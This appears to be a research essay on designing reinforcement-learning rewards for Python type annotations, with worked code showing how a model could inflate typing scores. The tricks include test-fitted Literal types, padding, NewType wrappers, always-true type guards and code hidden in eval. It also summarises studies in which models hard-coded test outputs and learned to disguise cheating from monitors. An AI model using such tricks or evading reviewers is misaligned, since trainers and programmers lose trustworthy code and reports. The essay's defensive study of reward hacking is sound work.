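| `Optional[Path]` | `Union[str, Path, None]` | Too wide | 0.67 |
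| `Union[float, ndarray]` | `ndarray` | Too narrow | 0.50 |
| `Sequence[int]` | `list[int]` | Narrower | 0.85 |

*Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) reports similar mistakes in 12 TypyBench projects. In Poetry, a Python package manager, a function receives the location of a certificate. The coding assistant Aider gave this parameter the type `str` or `None`, although the calling code passes a `Path` object. In Rich, a library for formatting text, every call within the project passes a border style as a string, so an automatic analysis inferred `str`. The developers had chosen a wider type because the library's users can also pass `Style` objects. A reward that favored precision might train a model to choose such narrow types.

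Type checkers miss many of these differences. Oh and colleagues replaced each type that differed from the developers' with `Any` and ran Pyrefly again. In about 71% of cases, the number of errors stayed the same, so the replaced type had probably caused none. Some of the replaced types were valid alternatives, so the 71% is not the share of mistakes that Pyrefly missed.

The human annotations also show where developers chose `Any` themselves. About a third of the annotations that Aider wrote as plain `Any` matched the developers' own, as did about half of those from SALT, the team's system. A penalty based on counting `Any` would penalize all of these matches.

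### When the model is more precise than the reference

TypeSim gives a pair of types the same score regardless of which one is the human annotation, so a model loses points for being more precise than the annotator. Suppose the human annotation is `Optional[list[Any]]` and the model infers `Optional[list[str]]`. The two list types score ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5 and None matches exactly, so the total is 0.75. Copying the human annotation would score 1, so a model trained on TypeSim would learn to be vague where the human annotations are vague.

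*Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) changes TypeSim so that an `Any` inside a larger type always scores 0. If this also applies when both types contain `Any`, the vague and precise answers tie at 0.75, which removes the incentive to copy `Any` but still doesn't reward the precise answer.

They also fixed other faults. The original version ignored inherited methods, so a class could have a similarity of 0 to its own parent. It also skipped several common kinds of type, including those for functions passed as arguments. The new version still gives low scores to some correct answers, such as general types that list only the operations a function needs.

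A reward could instead treat the reference as a minimum. *Re:Form* (2025) does this for specifications in Dafny, a language for writing programs that a computer can prove correct. The model earns the reward if its specification accepts every input the reference accepts and guarantees at least as much about the result.

For Python types, a similar rule would give full credit to parameter types at least as wide as the reference and return types at least as narrow. Returning a `list` where people wrote `Sequence` would get full credit, while the narrow type for the border style in Rich would lose credit. Where the reference contains `Any`, the rule could accept any more precise type. The rule would need to be paired with a type checker, because a model could otherwise write `object` for every parameter or replace `Any` with an arbitrary type.

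### Would these measures work as a reward?

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained a model on these measures. TypyBench sets aside 20 repositories for training, with about 60,000 types to infer, but Dong and colleagues only prompted existing models. The closest training experiment is in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, which includes a reward for similarity to a reference solution. That reward compares the text and structure of whole programs, so it is a poor measure of types.

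TypeCheck would be a poor reward on its own because, like a pass-or-fail type check, it favors `Any` and missing types. Other types can also hide errors. In an example from Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, a tool annotated an addition function with a general type for values that support addition, and mypy then accepted a call that crashes because it adds a number to a string.

TypeSim discourages `Any` but encourages guessing. If the correct type is `list[str]`, the answer `list[Any]` scores 0.50 and the wrong answer `list[int]` scores 0.53. A model that doesn't know the element type would score higher by guessing one. A wrong guess is worse for programmers than `Any`, because they may rely on it.

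Combining the measures would help with both problems, for example with

reward = TypeSim − weight × new mypy errors per annotation.

`Any` would then get a low similarity score, and a wrong guess would reduce the reward if it caused an error, though many wrong guesses don't. A trainer could discourage guessing by giving credit for the types inside a container only when they are close to the reference.

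The larger obstacle is that a model writing a new program chooses its own functions and parameters, so there are no human annotations to compare its types with unless the task specifies the signatures. A trainer could instead reward the model for restoring deleted annotations in existing projects. This might also improve the types it writes in new code, but no experiment described here tests that.

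Another drawback of popular projects is that models may have already seen their annotations. In TypyBench, average similarity was 0.71 for repositories created before 2024 and 0.65 for newer ones, and Dong and colleagues consider this difference a possible sign of such exposure. A reward based on old repositories could partly reinforce remembering annotations instead of inferring types.

Newer models also leave less room for improvement. Oh and colleagues removed the annotations from a tenth of the files in each of their 12 projects, and GPT-5.5 restored about 93% of them exactly. The task was easier than TypyBench's because the other files kept their types. Some of the remaining 7% were probably valid alternatives, which a reward for matching the reference would also teach the model to avoid.

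## How a model could raise its typing score without better types

Without human annotations for comparison, a typing score has to be computed from the program alone, and a model can raise it by changing what the tool counts. There is already evidence of two such tricks. ReaL's models wrote empty programs during training, and coding agents use type assertions more often than people do. The tricks in the table below are harder to notice because the program usually still works and looks well typed.

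Each row compares a program before and after the trick. The first two measures come from mypy's expression report, and strict mode means mypy's `--strict`.

| Trick | Any count | Coverage ratio | Strict mode | What would detect it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Literal` return type fitted to the tests | Same | Same | Still passes | Hidden tests | Hard-coding observed in training; the annotation predicted |
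| Parameter type that fits only one caller | Same | Same | Still passes | Hidden calling code | Predicted |
| Padding with typed code | Same | Rises | No effect | A search for unused code | Predicted |
| `NewType` around an Any | Same | Rises | Fail becomes pass | Runtime type checks | Predicted |
| Class with one field of type `object` | Falls | Rises | Still passes | Hidden calling code | Predicted |
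| Type guard that always returns true | Falls | Rises | Fail becomes pass | Calling the guard with wrong values | Predicted |
| Weak code in an uncounted function | Falls | Rises | Still fails | Counting every function | Predicted |

### Types fitted to the tests

Suppose a function should double a number, and the tests try only 3 and 5.

```python
def double(n: int) -> Literal[6, 10]:
    if n == 3:
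        return 6
    return 10
```

The type `Literal[6, 10]` contains only the numbers 6 and 10. It has no `Any`, is narrower than `int`, and correctly describes this function, which gives the wrong answer for every input except 3 and 5. Mypy would reject this annotation on a correct program that returns `2 * n`, so a model that uses it has to hard-code the answers or add a cast.

Models do learn to hard-code answers. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that counted printing the expected outputs as success. Without a countermeasure, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. Before training and without such a prompt, only 0.9% of attempts used these shortcuts.

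A score that rewards narrower types could lead a model to write `Literal[6, 10]` even when it is no better than `int`. A penalty that counts uses of `Any` doesn't create this risk, because it scores both types the same.

### Wide parameters and narrow results

Narrower is not always better, because parameters and results work in opposite directions. A function is more useful when it accepts many kinds of value and promises something specific in return. This one needs only to loop over its argument:

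```python
def lengths(words: list[str]) -> list[int]:
    return [len(word) for word in words]
```

Even if the only visible caller passes a list, `Iterable[str]` is a better parameter type than `list[str]`, because the function would work just as well with a tuple or a set. `Iterable[str]` covers anything the program can loop over to get strings. For the result, `list[int]` is better than the wider `Sequence[int]`, which doesn't let the caller append to the list.

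The next table shows how mypy treats four pieces of calling code. It should accept the first two and reject the last two.

| Signature | Pass a tuple of words | Append a number to the result | Pass a number | Call `upper()` on a length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Iterable[str]` → `list[int]` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `list[str]` → `list[int]` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
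| `Iterable[str]` → `Sequence[int]` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `Any` → `Any` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The first three signatures contain no Any and pass strict mode, so an Any count can't tell them apart.

Worse types may even be more likely to pass a type checker. A narrower parameter type allows more operations inside the function, and a wider return type accepts more return values. If a program never calls a function, the safest way to pass is therefore to give the function narrow parameter types and a wide return type.

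The Python typing documentation's *Typing Best Practices* recommends abstract types such as `Iterable` for parameters and concrete types such as `list` for results. In the Python forum thread *Typing recommendation*, one participant calls this a good rule of thumb that makes interfaces needlessly difficult if programmers follow it too rigidly. For example, a string is also an iterable of strings, so a type checker accepts `lengths("cat")` with the wide version of `lengths`, and the call returns three ones. With the `list[str]` version, the checker reports the likely mistake.

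The same documentation advises against returning unions, because callers must check which type they got, and suggests `Any` where necessary. A penalty on `Any` would discourage that use of `Any`.

### Types that are too elaborate

Precise types can also be hard to read. Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) argues that elaborate types hinder coding agents. In his tests, agents performed worse when their working loop included a type check. They got the program running first, discovered the type errors late, and used much of their context (the text a model can consider at once) to fix them. Checking after every edit used even more context. Agents also misread the complicated types of some TypeScript libraries, and in Python they struggled with errors from checkers other than mypy.

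Ronacher gives no figures, and coding agents have improved a lot since August 2025. His argument is also about checks that an agent runs while it works. A check used only to compute the reward takes up no context, and the models trained with ReaL learned to write annotated programs in a single attempt.

Simple, precise types avoid most of the drawbacks Ronacher describes. His example of types that help is Go, whose type system is simple and strictly enforced. It is therefore worth rewarding a model for replacing `Any` with `int` or `list[str]`, but perhaps not for replacing it with a page of conditional types.

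Lee and colleagues found that coding agents already use more kinds of advanced type features than people do, so a model might not choose simple types by itself. A trainer could limit how deeply types may nest, and exempt an `Any` from the penalty when the alternative would exceed that limit.

### Padding

If 4 of the 20 expressions in a program have type Any, coverage is 80%. Two more lines raise it to 90%:

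```python
n: int = 0
n + n + n + n + n + n + n + n + n + n
```

Mypy counts one declared type, ten names and nine additions, so the program now has 4 Anys in 40 items. Giving one of the original four a precise type would have raised coverage only to 85%. In general, a program with a Anys among N items reaches coverage c after the addition of

a / (1 − c) − N

typed items. Here, 99% would take 380, which fits on one long line.

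A linter can find added code whose result the program never uses. It is harder to object to a calculation that the model has split into a dozen annotated steps if the program needs every step. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 ways to game a coding reward, including unused code and "Type Hint Gaming", which it defines as adding complex annotations without checking values at runtime.

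Using a count instead of a ratio removes the incentive to pad, because typed code then earns nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that work in many steps. One part of its reward penalizes useless steps, such as commands that do nothing or print a constant, but never rewards good ones, so an agent can't collect reward by adding steps.

A model can also lower a count of Anys without improving the types, by removing intermediate variables. `read_port` contains four Anys when it uses the variable `config`, but only two when written as `return loads(text)["port"]`. Counting only the places where an Any enters the program would prevent this, but dividing by the length of a reference solution wouldn't.

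### Cosmetic wrappers

`NewType` gives an existing type a new name that a type checker treats as a separate type. Programmers use it to avoid confusing, say, a port number with a user's ID. At runtime, calling the new type returns its argument unchanged.

```python
Port = NewType("Port", int)

def read_port(text: str) -> Port:
    return Port(loads(text)["port"])
```

Mypy accepts the Any from `loads` as an `int` and gives the result the type `Port`. The function still has two Anys, as it did when it returned the value directly, but its coverage rises from 67% to 75% and it now passes strict mode. The call to `Port` works like a cast, but a search for casts wouldn't find it.

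Replacing `Port(...)` with `int(...)` leaves all three scores unchanged, even though `int` converts a port stored as text to a number, while `Port` returns the text.

A model can also hide a value in a class:

```python
@dataclass
class Config:
    value: object

def load(text: str) -> Config:
    return Config(loads(text))
```

If `load` previously returned `Any`, this removes an explicit `Any`, and every later use of the result has a precise type. The signature looks informative but gives callers no information about the contents. The class is safer than `Any` because `object` allows few operations, but the model may add a cast wherever it uses `value`.

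Unit tests often detect a wrapper class in the main function, because the function returns a `Config` where the test requires a number or a dictionary. They don't detect a wrapper class that the program uses only internally, and they never detect `NewType`, because it doesn't change the value at runtime.

### Type guards that always return true

The TypeScript trick of writing a type guard that checks nothing also works in Python, where a guard has the return type `TypeIs[T]` or `TypeGuard[T]`.

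```python
def is_port(value: object) -> TypeIs[int]:
    return True

def read_port(text: str) -> int:
    config: dict[str, object] = loads(text)
    port = config["port"]
    if is_port(port):
        return port
    raise ValueError("invalid port")
```

This version passes mypy under every setting compared earlier, and its only Any comes from the call to `loads`. Changing `return True` to `return isinstance(value, int)` makes the guard correct and leaves the scores unchanged. If the port is stored as text, the correct guard leads to a clear error, while the false one lets `read_port` return the text.

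Type checkers don't check whether a type guard actually tests for the type it declares. Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) 742 requires them to verify only that a `TypeIs` function returns a Boolean. According to mypy's *Type narrowing* documentation, mypy accepts even a guard that declares every string to be an integer, on the assumption that developers who bother to learn about guards care about type safety. That assumption is fair for people, but not for a model rewarded during training for passing the check.

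Guards can also be wrong in less obvious ways. The Python typing documentation's *Type Narrowing* describes a `TypeIs[int]` function that returns true only for positive integers. If a value is either an integer or a string and the guard returns false, the checker treats the value as a string. The program may then try to join −1 to a string and crash. Searching for functions that only return `True` would miss this guard.

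The Unsoundness Checker, a student project at the University of Glasgow, warns about every function that returns `TypeIs`. Its page *typing.TypeIs used* shows the same warning for a correct guard and a false one, while mypy, pyright and ty report neither. Penalizing this warning would therefore discourage correct guards too. A model could avoid the penalty by writing `isinstance` directly in the code, as the page recommends, which would be an improvement.

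A better test is to run the guard. The reward program could call `is_port` with a positive number, a negative number, a string, a list and `None`, and compare each result with the value's actual type. That would catch both faulty guards. It would be less reliable for types that Python can't easily check at runtime, such as functions with particular parameter types.

### Weak code where nobody counts it

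Mypy's expression report skips functions without annotations, and tools that count annotation places skip names that begin with an underscore. A helper function can use both gaps:

```python
def _fetch(text):
    return loads(text)["port"]

def read_port(text: str) -> int:
    return _fetch(text)
```

The Any count falls from two to one, and coverage rises from 67% to 80%. Every annotation position that Pyrefly counts has a precise type, but strict mode rejects the helper because it has no annotations.

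A model can hide code more thoroughly by putting it in a string and running it with `eval`, a method Deshpande and colleagues also list. Mypy checks only the call to `eval`, which returns Any, however much code the string contains. The program passes strict mode if it assigns the result to an annotated variable. Safe-looking wrappers around unsafe code in Rust have a similar effect.

These tricks are easy to detect. A trainer can count every function, whatever its name, and require annotations on all of them. The trainer can also reject any program that uses `eval` or `exec`, since few programming tasks need either.

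### Checking signatures with hidden calling code

A trainer could measure types more directly with code like the four pieces that called `lengths`. The trainer would write such code for each task, keep it hidden from the model, and run a type checker on it together with the generated program. The checker should accept correct calls and report errors for misuse.

Signatures need to be tested with both correct and incorrect calls. Testing only correct calls would favor `Any`, which accepts everything, while testing only incorrect calls would favor signatures that reject everything, such as one with a parameter of type `Never`, which no value fits.

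In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a similar reward for specifications in Dafny. A specification's preconditions restrict the input, as a parameter type does, and its postconditions describe the result, as a return type does. Dafny proves that the program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is useful. A specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every element, which would allow the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

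To detect such weakness, Huang and colleagues ran each program, recorded its real outputs and asked a language model for plausible wrong ones. A good specification rejects the wrong outputs. The reward was

reward = 0.05 × extracted + 0.15 × compiles + 0.30 × proved + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected.

The last term counted only if Dafny had proved the program correct against the specification. A specification scored zero if it was trivially true, added unproved assumptions, or altered the program. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes would score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

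On 232 programs from a collection not used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before reinforcement learning. The share of its specifications that Dafny could prove nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Both rates are still low. The rejection rate is also similar to the measure used in training, but the score on a separate comparison with reference specifications rose too, from 2.9% to 5.9%.

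Huang and colleagues also trained a model with a pass-or-fail reward for writing specifications at least as strong as a reference. Its specifications rejected only 17.6% of wrong outputs. In one example, the reference described what must be true if a search succeeds, but not if it fails. A specification only slightly stronger than the reference earned the full pass-or-fail reward, though it rejected just 5 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with the graded reward wrote one that rejected all 8. This is a reason to be cautious about using human annotations as the minimum standard for types, since people often leave them vague.

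Rewarding strictness alone failed when Huang and colleagues tried it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the reward for proofs, and with it the condition on the last term, raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22% to 29%, but Dafny could prove fewer of the specifications than before reinforcement learning. The equivalent safeguard for types would be to give a signature no credit for rejecting misuse unless it accepts all the correct calls. Only the first of the four signatures for `lengths` would then earn anything.

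Huang and colleagues spent only about $250 on language models to prepare tests for 5,002 programs. Hidden calling code covers less, though. It can only call functions whose names the task specifies, so it can't check helper functions that the model invents.

### Runtime checks and a second type checker

A program can compare values with annotations while it runs. Checking every function this way during the unit tests would catch a false guard, cast or `NewType` as soon as a value of the wrong type passed through it. The tests would need to include malformed input, such as a port stored as text, but not the expected output, because the function should either return a value that fits its annotation or raise an exception.

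Runtime checks miss mistakes in code that the tests never run. They are also slow for large collections, because confirming that a value is a `list[str]` means examining every element. Mypy's documentation gives this as a reason why casts check nothing. Some types can only be partly checked. For example, Python can test whether an object has the methods that a protocol requires, but not whether those methods have the right parameter types.

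Runtime checks alone favor vague types, as a type checker does, because every value fits `Any` and `object`. They work best alongside a penalty on `Any`, which discourages missing type information while the checks discourage false information. Neither would detect a needlessly narrow parameter type if the tests only use arguments of that type.

Adding a second type checker helps less than one might expect. The GitHub repository *unsoundness* collects functions that claim to turn an integer into a string but return the integer unchanged. Mypy and pyright accept all of them without an error. The examples fall into 16 categories, and most of these don't involve `Any`, casts or suppression comments. One of the tricks in *Collecting examples of unsoundness*, the forum thread that announced the repository, works like this:

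```python
class Label:
    def __init__(self, number: int) -> None:
        self.text = str(number)

class RawLabel(Label):
    def __init__(self, text: str) -> None:
        self.text = text

def make_text(kind: type[Label], number: int) -> str:
    return kind(number).text
```

Calling `make_text(RawLabel, 80)` returns the number 80, although the declared result is a string. Both checkers allow a subclass to change the parameters of its constructor, so neither reports an error. The code contains no `Any`. A runtime check would catch the mismatch, because the constructor of `RawLabel` receives a number instead of a string.

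A second checker catches mistakes that the first one misses. The repository keeps these cases in a separate folder. But each checker also rejects some correct programs, and requiring a program to pass both combines their false alarms. A model might then learn to write types that both checkers accept instead of the clearest ones.

### Review by a language model

A language model can judge things that no count measures, such as whether a wrapper class has a purpose. Deshpande and colleagues tested how well models detect gaming in 517 coding sessions, 249 of which contained no gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions from instructions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

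GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested in January 2026, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. The score is the average of F1 for honest sessions and F1 for dishonest ones, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Models were good at recognizing altered tests but poor at recognizing manipulated style, the category that includes type hint gaming. Newer models may well do better.

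Comparing programs would fit easily into GRPO, which already works with groups of them. But the models did worse when more of the sessions in a group were dishonest. If a trick spreads during training, most programs in a group may eventually use it, and the reviewer would then find it hardest to recognize.

A reviewer also influences the model in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. A larger model reviewed the answers, and Qwen3-4B received less reward if the reviewer noticed cheating. Qwen3-4B learned to make its cheating look legitimate. With the reviewer, 29% of cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without one, and the share that printed labelled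 test results rose from 5% to 21%.

Switching reviewers would not have solved this. The reviewer used in training became 43% less accurate on these answers, and three reviewers not used in training became 30–34% less accurate. For typing, one precaution is to remove comments and explanations before the review so that the reviewer judges only the code, though identifiers such as `validated_config` could still mislead it.

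### What happened when trainers punished detected gaming

When a detector finds a trick in a program, a trainer can subtract reward or leave the program out of training. Both experiments described here involved models that cheated on programming tests, though neither involved types.

Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on a detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes code:

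reward = tests passed (1 or 0) − weight × detector score (0 to 1).

The table shows the results on new problems after training on a mixture that included some problems only a cheater could pass.

| Penalty weight | Reward for cheating if fully detected | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
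| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest solution that fails the tests earns a reward of about 0. With a penalty weight of 0.5, cheating earns more than that even when the detector is certain, so the penalty had almost no effect. A typing penalty would fail in the same way if a false type guard added more to the reward than its detection subtracted, because the model would still gain reward by using it.

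The kind of detector also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on the words in the code, the model learned to avoid those words, mostly by leaving out comments. By step 240, cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. A detector based on code structure and on values copied from the tests remained effective over the same period, with cheating at 1.2%. This is encouraging for typing, where most detectors would also examine structure. But there are many ways to write a false guard or wrapper, so a model might have more ways to avoid a structural rule.

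Wong and colleagues had less success. Most of their runs still ended in cheating, whether they used their reviewer or a detector trained on the model's internal activity in other tasks. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, did as well or better. A real detector repeats its mistakes, so a model can exploit them in a way it can't exploit random ones. Any fixed rule about types has the same weakness, because a rule that misses a guard once will keep missing it.

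They also found that penalties can be too strong. Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, but with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model writing only wrong answers that the detector didn't flag. Jiang and colleagues used much larger weights without such a collapse. One likely reason is that they had trained their detector on cheating in the same kind of task. When Wong and colleagues trained theirs that way, it also suppressed cheating, although in new runs the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that lowered the detector's scores.

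Leaving cases out of training when the detector of internal activity caught them prevented those shifts completely, but the model could still cheat in ways the detector had missed from the start. Leaving out the cases that the reviewer caught did not help.

A simple calculation shows why leaving cases out is the weaker measure. Suppose a trick adds 0.2 to the reward, and a detector catches it 60% of the time. If the trainer drops the detected programs, the other 40% keep their 0.2, and training still reinforces the trick. With a penalty P, and a detector that also flags 5% of honest programs, the trick stops paying when

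0.2 − 0.6P < −0.05P,

which means P > 0.36. This assumes that the detection rate stays at 60%, and in Wong and colleagues' experiments it would probably have fallen.

The detector should look for failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on cheating that had passed the visible tests. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these detectors were poor at recognizing failed attempts, and most of them ranked honest programs as more suspicious than those attempts. A false type guard reflects the same habit whether or not the program passes its tests, so a trainer should penalize it in both cases.

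When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, 60% of runs without a detector ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hard problems. More honest attempts succeeded, so the model had less to gain from a shortcut. Training with typing rewards could likewise start with programs whose precise types are short and familiar, then move on to code where the model is more likely to resort to `Any`.
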